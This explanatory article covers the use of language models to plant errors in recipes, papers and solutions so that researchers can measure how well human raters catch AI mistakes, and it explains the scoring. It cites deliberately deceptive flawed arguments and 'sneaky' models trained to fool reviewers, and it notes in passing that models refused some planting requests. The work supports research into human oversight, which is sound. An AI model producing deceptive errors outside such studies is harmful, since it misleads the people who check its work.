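# Planting errors with a language model to test whether human raters catch them

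## What planting errors is and where the method comes from

Planting errors is a way of measuring how well people check written work. An experimenter puts a mistake into a text known to be correct, records where it is, and gives the text to people who don't know where it is. The detection rate is the share of these texts in which they report the mistake. Software engineers, employers of online pieceworkers and airport security authorities have used versions of the method. In a recent version, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes the mistake, and the texts are step-by-step procedures like those people now ask AI systems to write, such as recipes or repair instructions.

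### Why approval alone tells so little

A rater is a person asked to judge whether an AI's output is correct. Suppose a rater reads 100 AI-written procedures, approves 95 and objects to five. Those five may be the only faulty procedures, or there may be 25 faulty procedures and the rater caught five and missed the other 20. The number of approvals is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing which procedures were wrong, and ordinary AI outputs don't come with that information.

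Paying experts to write an answer key is slow, and the result is often disputed. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions for research on overseeing AI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had at least two qualified people check every sentence of 452 arguments written by two OpenAI models from 2023. In surgical medicine, one reviewer saw a problem and the other did not in 479 of 2,383 sentences, about one in five. For another part of the collection, clinicians worked through 319 medical exam questions with internet access and reported a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 of the questions, neither of the two clinicians reached the official answer. These questions were hard, and most were chosen because a language model had failed them, so a bread recipe should be easier to settle.

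Planting an error avoids most of that expense because the experimenter already knows where the mistake is. A *planted error* is a mistake deliberately put into a procedure known to be correct, with a record of what and where it is. A *natural error* is a mistake the AI made by itself. Planted errors stand in for natural errors, which are the ones that matter outside the experiment. A *clean control* is a procedure with no planted error, which the experimenter mixes in with the flawed ones. Without clean controls, a rater who called every procedure wrong would get a perfect score.

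### A loaf with too much salt

Take a recipe for bread with 500 g of flour, 350 g of water and salt at 2% of the flour, which is 10 g. To plant an error, the experimenter changes what the 2% is a percentage of. A rater who receives the flawed version reads something like this:

1. Weigh out 500 g of flour and 350 g of water.
2. Weigh out salt at 2% of the flour and water together, which comes to 17 g.
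3. Mix the dough with the yeast, knead it and leave it to rise.

The rater sees only the recipe and the question below it, "Is this procedure correct, and if not, what is wrong with it?" The experimenter keeps a record that the rater never sees.

| What the experimenter records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Step 2 |
| Correct text | Salt at 2% of the flour, 10 g |
| Planted text | Salt at 2% of the flour and water together, 17 g |
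| Nature of the error | Percentage taken of the wrong total |
| Effect | 7 g too much salt, or 70% more than the recipe needs |

The arithmetic in step 2 is correct, since two per cent of 850 g is 17 g, and a rater who checks it with a calculator may well trust the recipe more afterwards. To catch the error, the rater has to know that bakers calculate salt as a percentage of the flour weight alone, or have made enough bread to recognise that 17 g is a lot for a loaf of this size. Another rater receives the same recipe with 10 g of salt, as a clean control, and should approve it.

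### Judging a procedure and judging an answer

Checking a final answer can take a single comparison, such as a candidate's 41 against the 42 in the exam key. A procedure can't be checked this way, partly because its steps depend on one another. If a planted error changes the salt in a bread recipe from 10 g to 17 g, the original rising time may become too short, because salt slows yeast. The rising step is then wrong even though its text hasn't changed. A rater who checks only whether each step looks sensible on its own can approve them all.

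In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that checking an AI system's plan of the steps it will take is harder than verifying an outcome, because the user has to decide whether the approach is suitable. They add that people may accept such plans uncritically when the plans look coherent and plausible. This point draws on earlier research into people's deference to automated advice, most of which looked at single predictions and recommendations. They note that few researchers had studied how people check plans.

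There is some direct evidence that people can notice a bad result and still miss the step that caused it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants supervised AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and could review a record of the agent's actions. In five trials, they failed to identify an error. In three of those, all from the cooking game Overcooked, participants noticed an unexpected outcome and looked for the cause but did not find the first wrong step. They said the agent had kept working after its mistake, and they had assumed it would correct the problem later. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but the participants' explanation is plausible. It would also apply to a written procedure, since readers have little reason to go back to step 2 when the text continues confidently to step 3.

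A wrong procedure can also reach the right answer. For one of their datasets, Recchia and colleagues had a language model corrupt worked solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, finance and neighbouring subjects. Of the 95 corrupted solutions they kept after checking by hand, four still reached the correct answer despite significant calculation errors. A rater who looked only at the final answer would have passed all four. A rater may also reject a flawed procedure for a bad reason, such as objecting to the flour in a recipe when the problem is the salt. Recchia and colleagues complain that researchers studying AI oversight have mostly measured whether the judge reached the right yes-or-no verdict, and have paid far less attention to whether the judge found the real problem. An experimenter who has a record of where the error is and what is wrong can check that as well.

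### Older uses of the method

The idea of planting errors is decades older than AI-written text. Operators of SAGE, an American Cold War air-defence system, watched radar screens through long shifts in which almost nothing happened, and artificial aircraft on the screen kept them alert. Because the system controlled these aircraft, supervisors could also use them to check how well each operator was watching. In 1971 Gerald Weinberg, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, suggested doing the same with programmers by planting bugs in a program, without revealing where, and seeing how many the programmer finds. He meant this as training and as a cure for overconfidence. He conceded that fake bugs could not be as convincing as fake aircraft on a radar screen.

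Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, written for the US Navy, credits Harlan Mills of IBM with first proposing what engineers came to call error seeding. A manager adds a known number of errors to a program and gives it to testers, who find some of the added errors and some of the program's own. The manager uses the share of added errors they catch to estimate how many of the program's own errors are still in it. Farr traces the reasoning to the way biologists estimate the size of an animal population, by releasing tagged animals and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The technique therefore measured the testers' performance only as a way to judge the program.

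The estimate holds only if the added errors resemble the program's own. Farr thought this impossible to check, especially late in development, when testers have removed the easy mistakes and only very subtle ones remain. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a later experiment with 408 seeded programs, found that seeded errors can be made arbitrarily hard to locate, though they are not all equally hard. Every later use of the method faces some form of the problem Farr raised.

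Employers on crowdsourcing platforms used the same method commercially. They pay large numbers of strangers to do small tasks, such as labelling pictures, and cannot check every answer. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) reports that industry commonly measures workers' performance and the quality of their data with "gold" tasks, whose answers the employer already knows. A gold task has to look like the rest of the work, but it need not contain a mistake. The paper proposes a way to produce gold tasks automatically, which suggests that employers found them troublesome to make by hand.

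Airports use the method on the largest scale. After a 1990 law directed the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security, the agency developed threat image projection, which inserts false images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray pictures that screeners see as they work. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) set out to learn whether the false images improved and maintained screeners' detection of explosives, and whether supervisors could use them to monitor individual screeners. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the system would soon reach checkpoints and that officials hoped the images would make screeners more diligent. The Transportation Security Administration, which later took over the checkpoints, said on its page *Threat Image Projection* that the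 images keep officers attentive and that the results allow it to evaluate individuals and shape their training.

Airports now project such images onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, a 2025 study by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in daily screening, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Part of the purpose of the false images is to counteract this weakness, which they also measure, by making threats more frequent. This is good for security but makes the score harder to interpret, because it describes screeners who already see false threats regularly.

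Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them rather than chance. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. Screeners' scores also predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An experiment with written procedures will seldom show one rater 100 planted errors, because each procedure takes minutes to read, so its results are more reliable for a group of raters than for any one of them.

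Airport screening also has an equivalent of clean controls. When the system pastes a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag, it records only hits and misses. Other systems show stored images of whole bags. Buser and colleagues explain that airports can then include bags with no threat and count how often screeners raise a false alarm.

### What language models changed

In all of these settings, somebody had to make the false items. This was easiest at airports, where a stored X-ray of a knife can be added to the image of any suitcase. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues managed with two libraries of about 1,000 images each, although screeners at another airport thought roughly a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Errors in text cannot be reused this way, because each has to fit the procedure around it. For example, a believable mistake in a bread recipe,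 such as 17 grams of salt, would make no sense in instructions for changing a bicycle tyre. Until recently, writing a convincing error took a person who understood the procedure well. Recchia and colleagues note that as late as 2024, researchers who wanted subtle bugs in computer code hired contractors to write them. Recchia and colleagues built their own collection because few long flawed solutions with the errors marked were available.

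A language model can write an error to fit almost any text within seconds. To corrupt their worked solutions, Recchia and colleagues split each one into numbered steps and asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for a wrong version, along with the error's location and its effect on the result. GPT-4's response therefore also gave the experimenters a record of the error. *APTBench* (2025), which tests language models rather than people, includes a prompt for turning a correct set of instructions into plausible wrong ones. The model moves a step ahead of another that it depends on, leaves out an essential step or adds a harmful one. It writes two or three versions of each kind, so a single request yields six to nine flawed procedures.

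A language model can draft flawed answers quickly, but the drafts are not always good. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write 198 flawed answers to difficult science questions, intended to deceive non-experts. Specialists reviewed the drafts and changed 165 of them.

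## How a language model writes a planted error and how the error is checked

Most of the effort of planting an error goes into preparing the text beforehand and checking the model's draft afterwards.

### Making the error

The experimenter first checks that the source procedure is correct. Suppose a bread recipe already gives the wrong oven temperature, and the experimenter plants an error about the salt. A rater who objects to the temperature is right, but the experimenter has a record only of the salt error and will count the objection as a false alarm. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers with help from Claude, Anthropic's model, and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors but made 512 comments in all. Litvak had not checked the original papers for errors, so nobody knows how many of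 the other comments were right.

Next, the steps are numbered so that the model and the experimenter can both identify exactly where the error is. Renumbering and rearranging can also introduce mistakes. When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 rearrange the correct explanations of 191 difficult science questions into numbered steps, specialists revised or rewrote 45 of the results. Experts therefore need to check error-free controls that a model has reformatted, just as they check the flawed versions.

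The experimenter then chooses a step and a kind of error. Many combinations don't work, since a recipe that never mentions temperature can't have a wrong temperature. *OptArgus* (2026) lists 83 kinds of error in mathematical models of planning problems, but could produce clean examples of only 58 kinds from 484 verified models. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, two language models judge which kinds of error suit a given answer, and a third plants only the kinds that both selected. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program to list the places in a research paper where an error could go, and a language model picks from the list. The model's choices differed only modestly from random ones, mainly in favoring longer equations.

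Having the model plan the error before it edits anything probably helps. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a description written first can guide the edit, while an explanation written afterward may only justify whatever the model changed. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on AI reviewing at a large conference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to describe each error and say why a reviewer ought to catch it before quoting the original passage and writing the altered one.

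The experimenter also has to decide whether to change the rest of the text to match the error. If step 2 of the bread recipe now calls for 17 g of salt and the ingredients list still has 10 g, a rater can catch the error by comparing the two lines, without knowing anything about bread. If the list has 17 g as well, the rater needs to know how much salt a loaf takes. Researchers have done both. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses contradictions, such as an abstract that gives a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results give 2.25. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put a wrong answer into the middle of a worked solution and carried it through to the conclusion with small edits. Contradictions test careful reading, while errors carried through the text test knowledge of the subject, so the detection rate is hard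 to interpret if an experimenter mixes the two without recording which is which.

The last step is to record the error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the record gives the error's location, both versions of the text, the error's severity and the correct answer. A record may need to allow for more than one correct answer. *LabCompiler* (2026), which includes a test set of ordinary laboratory protocols with planted defects, treats its corrected text as one of several acceptable repairs. In the bread example, one rater might fix the error by weighing out 10 g of salt and another by writing "2% of the flour", but both have found the same error.

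### How much help GPT-4 needed

Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to plant errors in solutions for their collection *FindTheFlaws*. They started with 187 questions with expert-written solutions from an existing set, TheoremQA, and kept 95 corrupted solutions. They showed GPT-4 some examples of what they wanted, then revised its versions so that each error was well constructed and occurred at the step GPT-4 had named. They also corrected its explanations. They discarded some cases because GPT-4 had failed to introduce a reasonable error, and others because the original solution contained a mistake or was too brief to verify, so the survival rate of about half reflects the quality of the source material as much as GPT-4's ability.

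The 198 flawed answers to science questions had to meet a higher standard. Recchia and colleagues hired 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, and asked for errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet. The specialists accepted only 33 of GPT-4's drafts unchanged. They modified the other 165, and a modification could be anything from a small change to a complete rewrite. They had been told to make the errors harder to spot where they could, so a modified draft was not necessarily a failure, but the figure suggests that GPT-4 seldom wrote a deceptive argument that a specialist couldn't improve. Some of the difficulty came from the questions. The team changed the answer choices in 19 cases, most often because the specialists could not otherwise make a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

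Errors planted in computer programs can be checked more firmly, because the programs can be run. GPT-4 put a subtle bug into correct solutions to programming-competition problems, and the team ran the altered programs on the tests that came with each problem. They kept a program only if the tests confirmed the bug, and from these they selected 325 whose bugs GPT-4 itself had missed. Bugs chosen this way soon become easy for newer models to find. On the finished set of correct and buggy programs, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 70% correctly and o3-mini, a model from early 2025, judged 97%.

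GPT-4 was useful for writing first drafts and filling in the record, but people had to make the judgements. Recchia and colleagues used prompting alone. Other researchers trained a "sneaky" model to write convincing wrong solutions.

### Checking that the error is valid

A *valid planted error* is a planted change that experts agree makes the procedure wrong in a way that matters. Software can check that the text changed where the record shows it did, but not that the new text is wrong. In *When Rubrics Fail*, a program confirms that it can reconstruct the altered answer from the changes the model declared, which rules out undeclared edits. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar mechanical validator. If an edit fails, the model has to try again.

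Running a program can show whether a planted change is really an error. Checking that it compiles is a weaker test, because a program can still compile after a change that makes no difference to what it does. The validation script in *Tricky²* (2026) uses this weaker test on thousands of programs in which GPT-5 and an open model each planted one bug. Recipes and repair instructions come with no tests, so people have to judge the errors planted in them. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), annotators see the original and altered text side by side and label the error valid, invalid or ambiguous.

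The "ambiguous" label is necessary because many statements are wrong only in some circumstances. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), clinicians reviewed 89 sentences that researchers had planted as errors in medical cases and found 65 clearly false. The doubtful ones included statements whose truth depended on the setting. Procedures have the same problem. An experimenter might change a baking time from 35 minutes to 28 to plant an error, but 28 minutes could be right in a hot oven.

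A planted error can also be too minor to matter. If a bread recipe were changed from 10 g of salt to 12 g, most people would eat the bread without noticing. The best figures on this come from *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, in which two people independently inspected 35 of the 783 errors that GPT-5.4 had written. They agreed that 22 were valid errors that a reviewer should raise and that nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about four. Both accepted six of seven errors of correctness, but only three of seven in presentation and three of seven in how a paper described its significance. If the experimenter leaves minor errors in, raters who sensibly ignore them will appear to have missed something.

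The rater must also be able to find the error from the text alone, which is difficult when the error is an omission. Litvak's first batch of errors was so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them, and the harder errors that replaced them required deleting text as well as altering it. Seven of the final 100 errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this. That is reasonable, but the paper isn't necessarily wrong, since the researchers may have done both without saying so. Deleting the step in which the baker adds yeast does make the text wrong, because anyone who follows the remaining steps will get a flat loaf.

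If raters are to say where the error is, there should be one clear first error. A useful rule from *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) is that a step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong result does not count as an error. If step 2 of the recipe wrongly gives 17 g of salt and step 6 doubles it to 34 g for two loaves, only step 2 contains an error. Recchia and colleagues told their specialists to aim for a first error that other experts would agree on. To test this, they gave o3, an OpenAI model, the correct and flawed versions of each solution and asked it to describe the first error. They report that its description matched the recorded error for 90.5% of the TheoremQA solutions and 78.5% of the science answers. The science answers were meant to be deceptive, and a misleading early statement may be technically true, so people can reasonably disagree about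 whether the argument goes wrong there or later. Some of the mismatches may also be mistakes by o3, which stood in for a human expert.

Finally, the wording may reveal the error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* describes a filter that rejects any flawed solution containing phrases such as "I made a mistake", which language models sometimes leave in. The flawed version must also be within 15% of the original's length. Among solutions to questions from a law-school admission test, 96.6% met the length limit, compared with 68.2% for competition mathematics and 54.6% for graduate-level science. Gemini sometimes had to restructure a long derivation to carry the wrong answer through, and a restructured text can look different in ways unrelated to the error.

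Planting errors without a language model is one way to avoid stylistic traces. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses a program that makes fixed edits to worked mathematics, such as swapping two digits or changing a number by one or two, and pairs every flawed solution with its unedited original. This leaves the surrounding prose untouched, but it limits the experimenter to mistakes that a simple rule can produce. A rule that swaps digits can't produce an error such as taking the salt as a percentage of the wrong total.

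Some of these checks can conflict, because carrying an error through the whole text removes contradictions but requires more edits, which can introduce other mistakes. Five experts reviewed the planted errors for *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a study of financial documents, and removed any that might introduce unintended ones. The reviewers for *LabCompiler* checked that the parts of the protocol unrelated to the defect had not changed.

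### Filtering thousands of drafts

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated nearly all of this. They took 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, list each paper's main claims. For every claim, the model altered one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The researchers told the models to make a realistic conceptual mistake that a reader could identify from the text but that a master's student who had not read the paper closely would miss. The models occasionally refused to write false science, and the researchers discarded those cases.

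One example uses a paper about reviewers who collude to get each other's submissions. In the original, a reviewer who expresses interest in a submission doubles the score that the conference uses to match the two. Gemini changed the formula so that interest adds only 0.1 to the score. The altered line looks reasonable by itself, but the paper still reports that colluders obtained up to 30% of the submissions they wanted, which the weaker formula does not support. Because an edit like this can make distant passages wrong without changing them, a separate run of the model listed every passage that the error affected, and the team added these passages to the record.

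Xi and colleagues then filtered the errors in several stages.

| Stage | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Left after the model checked that each was a real error | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Left after the model removed those it judged easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Left after removing edits whose "original" text was not in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
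| Left after the model tried to find each error and succeeded with some | 1,560 | 632 |
| Left after the altered paper compiled as a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Used in the final set, one per paper | 448 | 265 |

Two difficulty filters removed most of the errors that were discarded. GPT-5 dismissed about four-fifths of its own errors as easy, and Gemini dismissed about a sixth. A model was supposed to find the remaining errors less than about 20% of the time, but when the same models looked for them, they found roughly half. The comparison is a little unfair because the models knew from the search prompt that an error had been planted, but it suggests that a model's estimate of an error's difficulty should not replace testing how often the error is found.

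The check that the planted errors were real removed 17 of Gemini's 4,025 and 49 of GPT-5's 9,154, about half a per cent in each case. Human annotators rejected a larger share. In a sample of 59 papers, they accepted 53 of Gemini's errors and 57 of GPT-5's. In the rejected cases, the model had restated an assumption or drawn attention to a weakness that the paper already had. The later filters may have raised the share of these invalid errors, because they discarded every error that a model found, and a change that breaks nothing is very hard to find. Experimenters who select for difficulty should have people check validity both before and after the selection.

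GPT-5, the best of five models, still located 39.1% of the errors when it could flag ten suspicious passages per paper. Xi and colleagues did not test human readers on the set.

### Asking for a particular kind of mistake

An experimenter who wants to know whether raters miss arithmetic slips more often than misconceptions needs errors of each kind, with the right labels. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, tested whether models can supply them. They used five categories of student error, which the bread recipe can illustrate:

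| Category | What goes wrong | In the bread recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A careless mistake in sound working | Working out 2% of 500 g as 12 g |
| Knowledge gap | A missing term, definition or formula | Not knowing what a baker's percentage is |
| Misconception | A mistaken idea of how something works | Believing that the percentage applies to flour and water together |
| Wrong choice | The wrong method for the problem | Following the method for a quick bread that needs no kneading |
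| Structural blindness | Overlooking how the parts interact | Forgetting that a sourdough starter already contains flour and water |

In a pilot, GPT-5 wrote one wrong answer in each category for 20 TheoremQA questions. Yang and Li judged that 18 of the 100 answers did not fit the requested category, including ten of the 20 written for structural blindness. When GPT-5 judged the same answers, it reported a mismatch in only 8% of them and in 20% of the structural-blindness answers. If half of the errors in a category belong in another, its detection rate is a poor measure of how often raters catch that kind of error.

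Yang and Li divided the work between two models. One writes the error, and the other checks whether it is wrong and fits the requested category. If the examiner rejects a draft, the writer tries again, in some versions after being shown the examiner's reasons. Yang and Li compared nine versions of this arrangement with three combinations of models, which gave 2,700 answers. A writer working alone, without being given the correct answer, produced a usable error of the requested kind 55% to 63% of the time. The best arrangements reached about 70%. Most differences between arrangements were small enough that a different set of 20 questions could have reversed them. The clearest gain, of 21 percentage points, came from showing OpenAI's o3 why its examiner, GPT-4o, had rejected a draft.

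The examiner was less useful as a simple filter. GPT-4o kept 38 of 100 drafts, of which 25 were valid, and threw away 37 other valid ones. GPT-5 kept 92 of 100 of its own drafts, which raised the valid share only from 62% to 65%. For knowledge gaps, the models were asked to write as somebody who lacked a piece of knowledge, but they often said that they weren't sure. Yang and Li counted 424 such answers as failures. They were right to do so, because an admission of doubt in a procedure would warn any rater who read it.

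These success rates are provisional because one of the two authors labelled all 2,700 answers while knowing which category each was meant to fit. That author could easily have counted borderline answers as matches as a result.

### How many drafts pass human review

The human checks of errors written by models from 2025 and 2026 produced quite different pass rates.

| Study | Model that wrote the errors | What people had to agree to | Passed |
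|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | A valid scientific error | 57 of 59 (97%) |
| Xi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A valid scientific error | 53 of 59 (90%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A language model, with a second check for typos and harmless edits | A genuine, well-formed error | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Yang and Li, one of the best arrangements | GPT-5 | Wrong, and of the requested kind | 70 of 100 (70%) |
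| *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* | GPT-5.4 | An error that a reviewer should raise | 22 of 35 (63%) |

Nguyen and colleagues did not accept seven of the planted errors. Five were ambiguous, and two were not errors. Most of the seven were changed numbers or altered claims about results.

The figures in the table vary more because of what each check required than because of which model wrote the errors. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 and has the lowest figure, but its errors had to be important as well as real. If the nine minor errors count as passes, its total rises from 22 of 35 to 31 of 35, or 89%, which is close to what Xi and colleagues found. Models of this generation can usually write a real error, but they are less reliable at writing one that a competent reader would think worth correcting. The samples are small, and 22 of 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from the mid-forties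 to the high seventies in percent. These figures cannot be compared with the 33 of 198 GPT-4 drafts that specialists accepted, because those specialists were trying to make every draft more deceptive.

All of these errors were in research papers or worked problems, and errors in everyday procedures may be easier to write and to judge. Assuming a pass rate of 63%, to be cautious, an experimenter who wants 100 valid errors should ask for about 160 drafts and have people read all of them. Litvak only spot-checked the 100 errors in the psychology papers and admits some unease about it. Doctoral-level biologists received $5 for each planted error they reviewed for *LabCompiler*, so two independent readings of 160 drafts would cost $1,600 at that rate.

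## What counts as catching an error

Studies of how people handle AI mistakes don't all measure the same behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates the outcomes measured in earlier research, including disagreeing with the AI, detecting its error and accepting its wrong prediction. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what a rater had to do to be counted as catching an error.

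### Rejecting, locating, explaining and correcting

Researchers often report four different achievements as one. In the bread recipe with 17 g of salt, they would look like this:

| Achievement | What the rater writes |
|---|---|
| Rejecting the output | "This recipe is wrong." |
| Naming the right step | "The mistake is in step 2." |
| Explaining the error | "Salt should be 2% of the flour, without the water." |
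| Correcting the error | "Use 10 g of salt." |

Researchers use *localisation* to mean naming the step that contains the error. A rater can name the right step, or give the right correction, without understanding the error. For example, a rater may point to step 2 because they think the salt should go in later, or may write "10 g" because a favourite recipe uses that much, without knowing what went wrong in the calculation.

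Suppose 20 raters read the flawed recipe and 12 reject it. Nine of them object to the salt. The other three wrongly object that 350 g of water is too much for 500 g of flour, which is an ordinary amount. The detection rate is 60% if any rejection counts as a catch, but 45% if the rater has to identify the salt. All 12 raters would have stopped the recipe from going out, but following the advice about the water would make the loaf drier without reducing the salt.

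Real raters show a similar gap. Recchia and colleagues had programmers judge GPT-4's explanations of whether a program worked. The programmers rejected 92% of the 633 explanations that reached the wrong conclusion, but their account of the flaw matched a reference account in only 60%. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from experts describing the same flaw differently. Among 314 explanations that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, the programmers' account matched the reference in 26%.

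People can also sense that something is wrong without knowing where it is. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, observers saw images of dense breast tissue for a quarter of a second. When they correctly reported a mass, they pointed to the right place only 11% of the time. Using a wider boundary around the mass raised this to 20%, compared with about 9% for guessing. An experimenter who plants an error in step 2 of a written procedure must likewise decide whether a rater who names step 3 gets any credit.

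Locating an error is sometimes hardly more difficult than noticing it. When the AI judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) flagged an error, they cited a passage affected by the planted change 94% to 98.5% of the time. The planted errors were replaced values that contradicted a source, so a judge who noticed the contradiction had probably already located the error.

Experimenters usually score localisation against the first wrong step, but explanations need their own grading rule. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice problems in users' requests, awards two points for the core cause, one for a related but incomplete reason and none for the wrong issue. On that scale, "check the salt" might earn one point, and the complaint about the water would earn none. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) already recorded the verdict, the first wrong step and the reason separately for solutions to school mathematics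 problems.

When raters correct a text, researchers need to separate the raters' words from the original. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to improve a flawed plan for a data analysis and then evaluate a flawed analysis, both without AI help. Each improved plan mixed an AI's text with the participant's edits, so the researchers credited a catch only when they could tie it to words the participant had written.

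A rater may also notice an error and change nothing. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and checked an AI system's ratings of the same videos. They agreed much less with planted errors than with correct AI outputs, but they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An expert who disagrees with the AI has no reason to change their own rating, so an experimenter who measured only revisions would have concluded that the experts hardly noticed the errors.

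### What clean controls reveal

Clean controls expose raters who reject everything, and they also show how much of an ordinary detection rate comes from objections to something other than the planted error. The three raters who disliked the water would presumably also object to it in the clean recipe, with 10 g of salt, where their objection would count as a false alarm.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a workplace test in which candidates correct an AI's draft. They argue that scoring only the errors candidates catch rewards suspicion, so their test also includes true but surprising statements. Candidates have to fix the errors and leave the correct material alone. A clean bread recipe could similarly include something unusual but right, such as a very long rise in the fridge.

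Clean controls should resemble the flawed procedures in everything but the planted error. In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained one planted error each. One of the two clean tasks was a warm-up with a 45-word draft, while the drafts in the flawed tasks had between 118 and 521 words. People may raise fewer false alarms on such a short draft because it contains less to object to.

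The main accuracy score in that experiment also combined two abilities, identifying the error in a flawed task and finding nothing wrong in a clean one. Somebody who approved everything would have been right on two out of five tasks. Ghosh and colleagues avoided part of the problem by also reporting accepted flawed outputs and rejected clean ones separately.

The rule for a false alarm should match the rule for a catch. If a rater has to identify the salt to earn a catch, but any complaint about a clean recipe is a false alarm, the comparison is unfair. The rater can lose credit for complaining about the water in the clean recipe but can't gain any for the same complaint about the flawed one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) deals with this by keeping two counts of false alarms. Its planted faults are citations of documents that newer ones have replaced, and an AI judge catches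 a fault only by giving that reason. On correct answers, the researchers keep one count of complaints that a document is out of date or not yet in force, and another of all complaints.

### Sensitivity and criterion

H is the detection rate, and F is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean controls that raters call flawed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, combines the two rates. It is simplest to apply when H and F come from the same yes-or-no verdict and localisation is reported separately.

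The theory treats a rater's suspicion as a quantity that varies from one procedure to the next. Flawed procedures arouse more suspicion on average than clean ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater objects whenever suspicion passes some threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, H and F are enough to calculate two things:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

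The *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for a rater who objects to flawed and clean procedures equally often. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The higher c is, the more suspicious the rater must be before objecting, and c is negative when the threshold is below the midpoint.

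The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0, and about 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1.

Imagine two raters, Ruth and Omar, who each judge 100 flawed procedures and 100 clean controls.

| | Ruth | Omar |
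|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, H | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | −0.253 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
| Criterion, c | about +0.29 | about −0.29 |

Omar catches 20 more errors than Ruth only because he objects more often. He is no better at telling flawed procedures from clean ones. Both are right 70% of the time, so an accuracy score would not distinguish them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises this concern about AI-assisted decisions, where different forms of help can lead to similar performance but change how much evidence people demand.

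Whether an employer should prefer Ruth or Omar depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Ruth misses 40 errors and raises 20 false alarms, while Omar misses 20 and raises 40. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a false alarm, Ruth's mistakes do 140 units of harm and Omar's do 100. Peh and colleagues give a general formula for the best threshold, which also depends on how common errors are.

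These measures can change the impression that a detection rate gives. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a criterion of about +0.72. They had slightly better sensitivity than Omar but caught little more than half as many errors, because they were far more reluctant to disagree. That reluctance also depends partly on the cut-off. The researchers counted an agreement score of 2 or lower as a catch, and a cut-off of 3 could not have lowered either rate.

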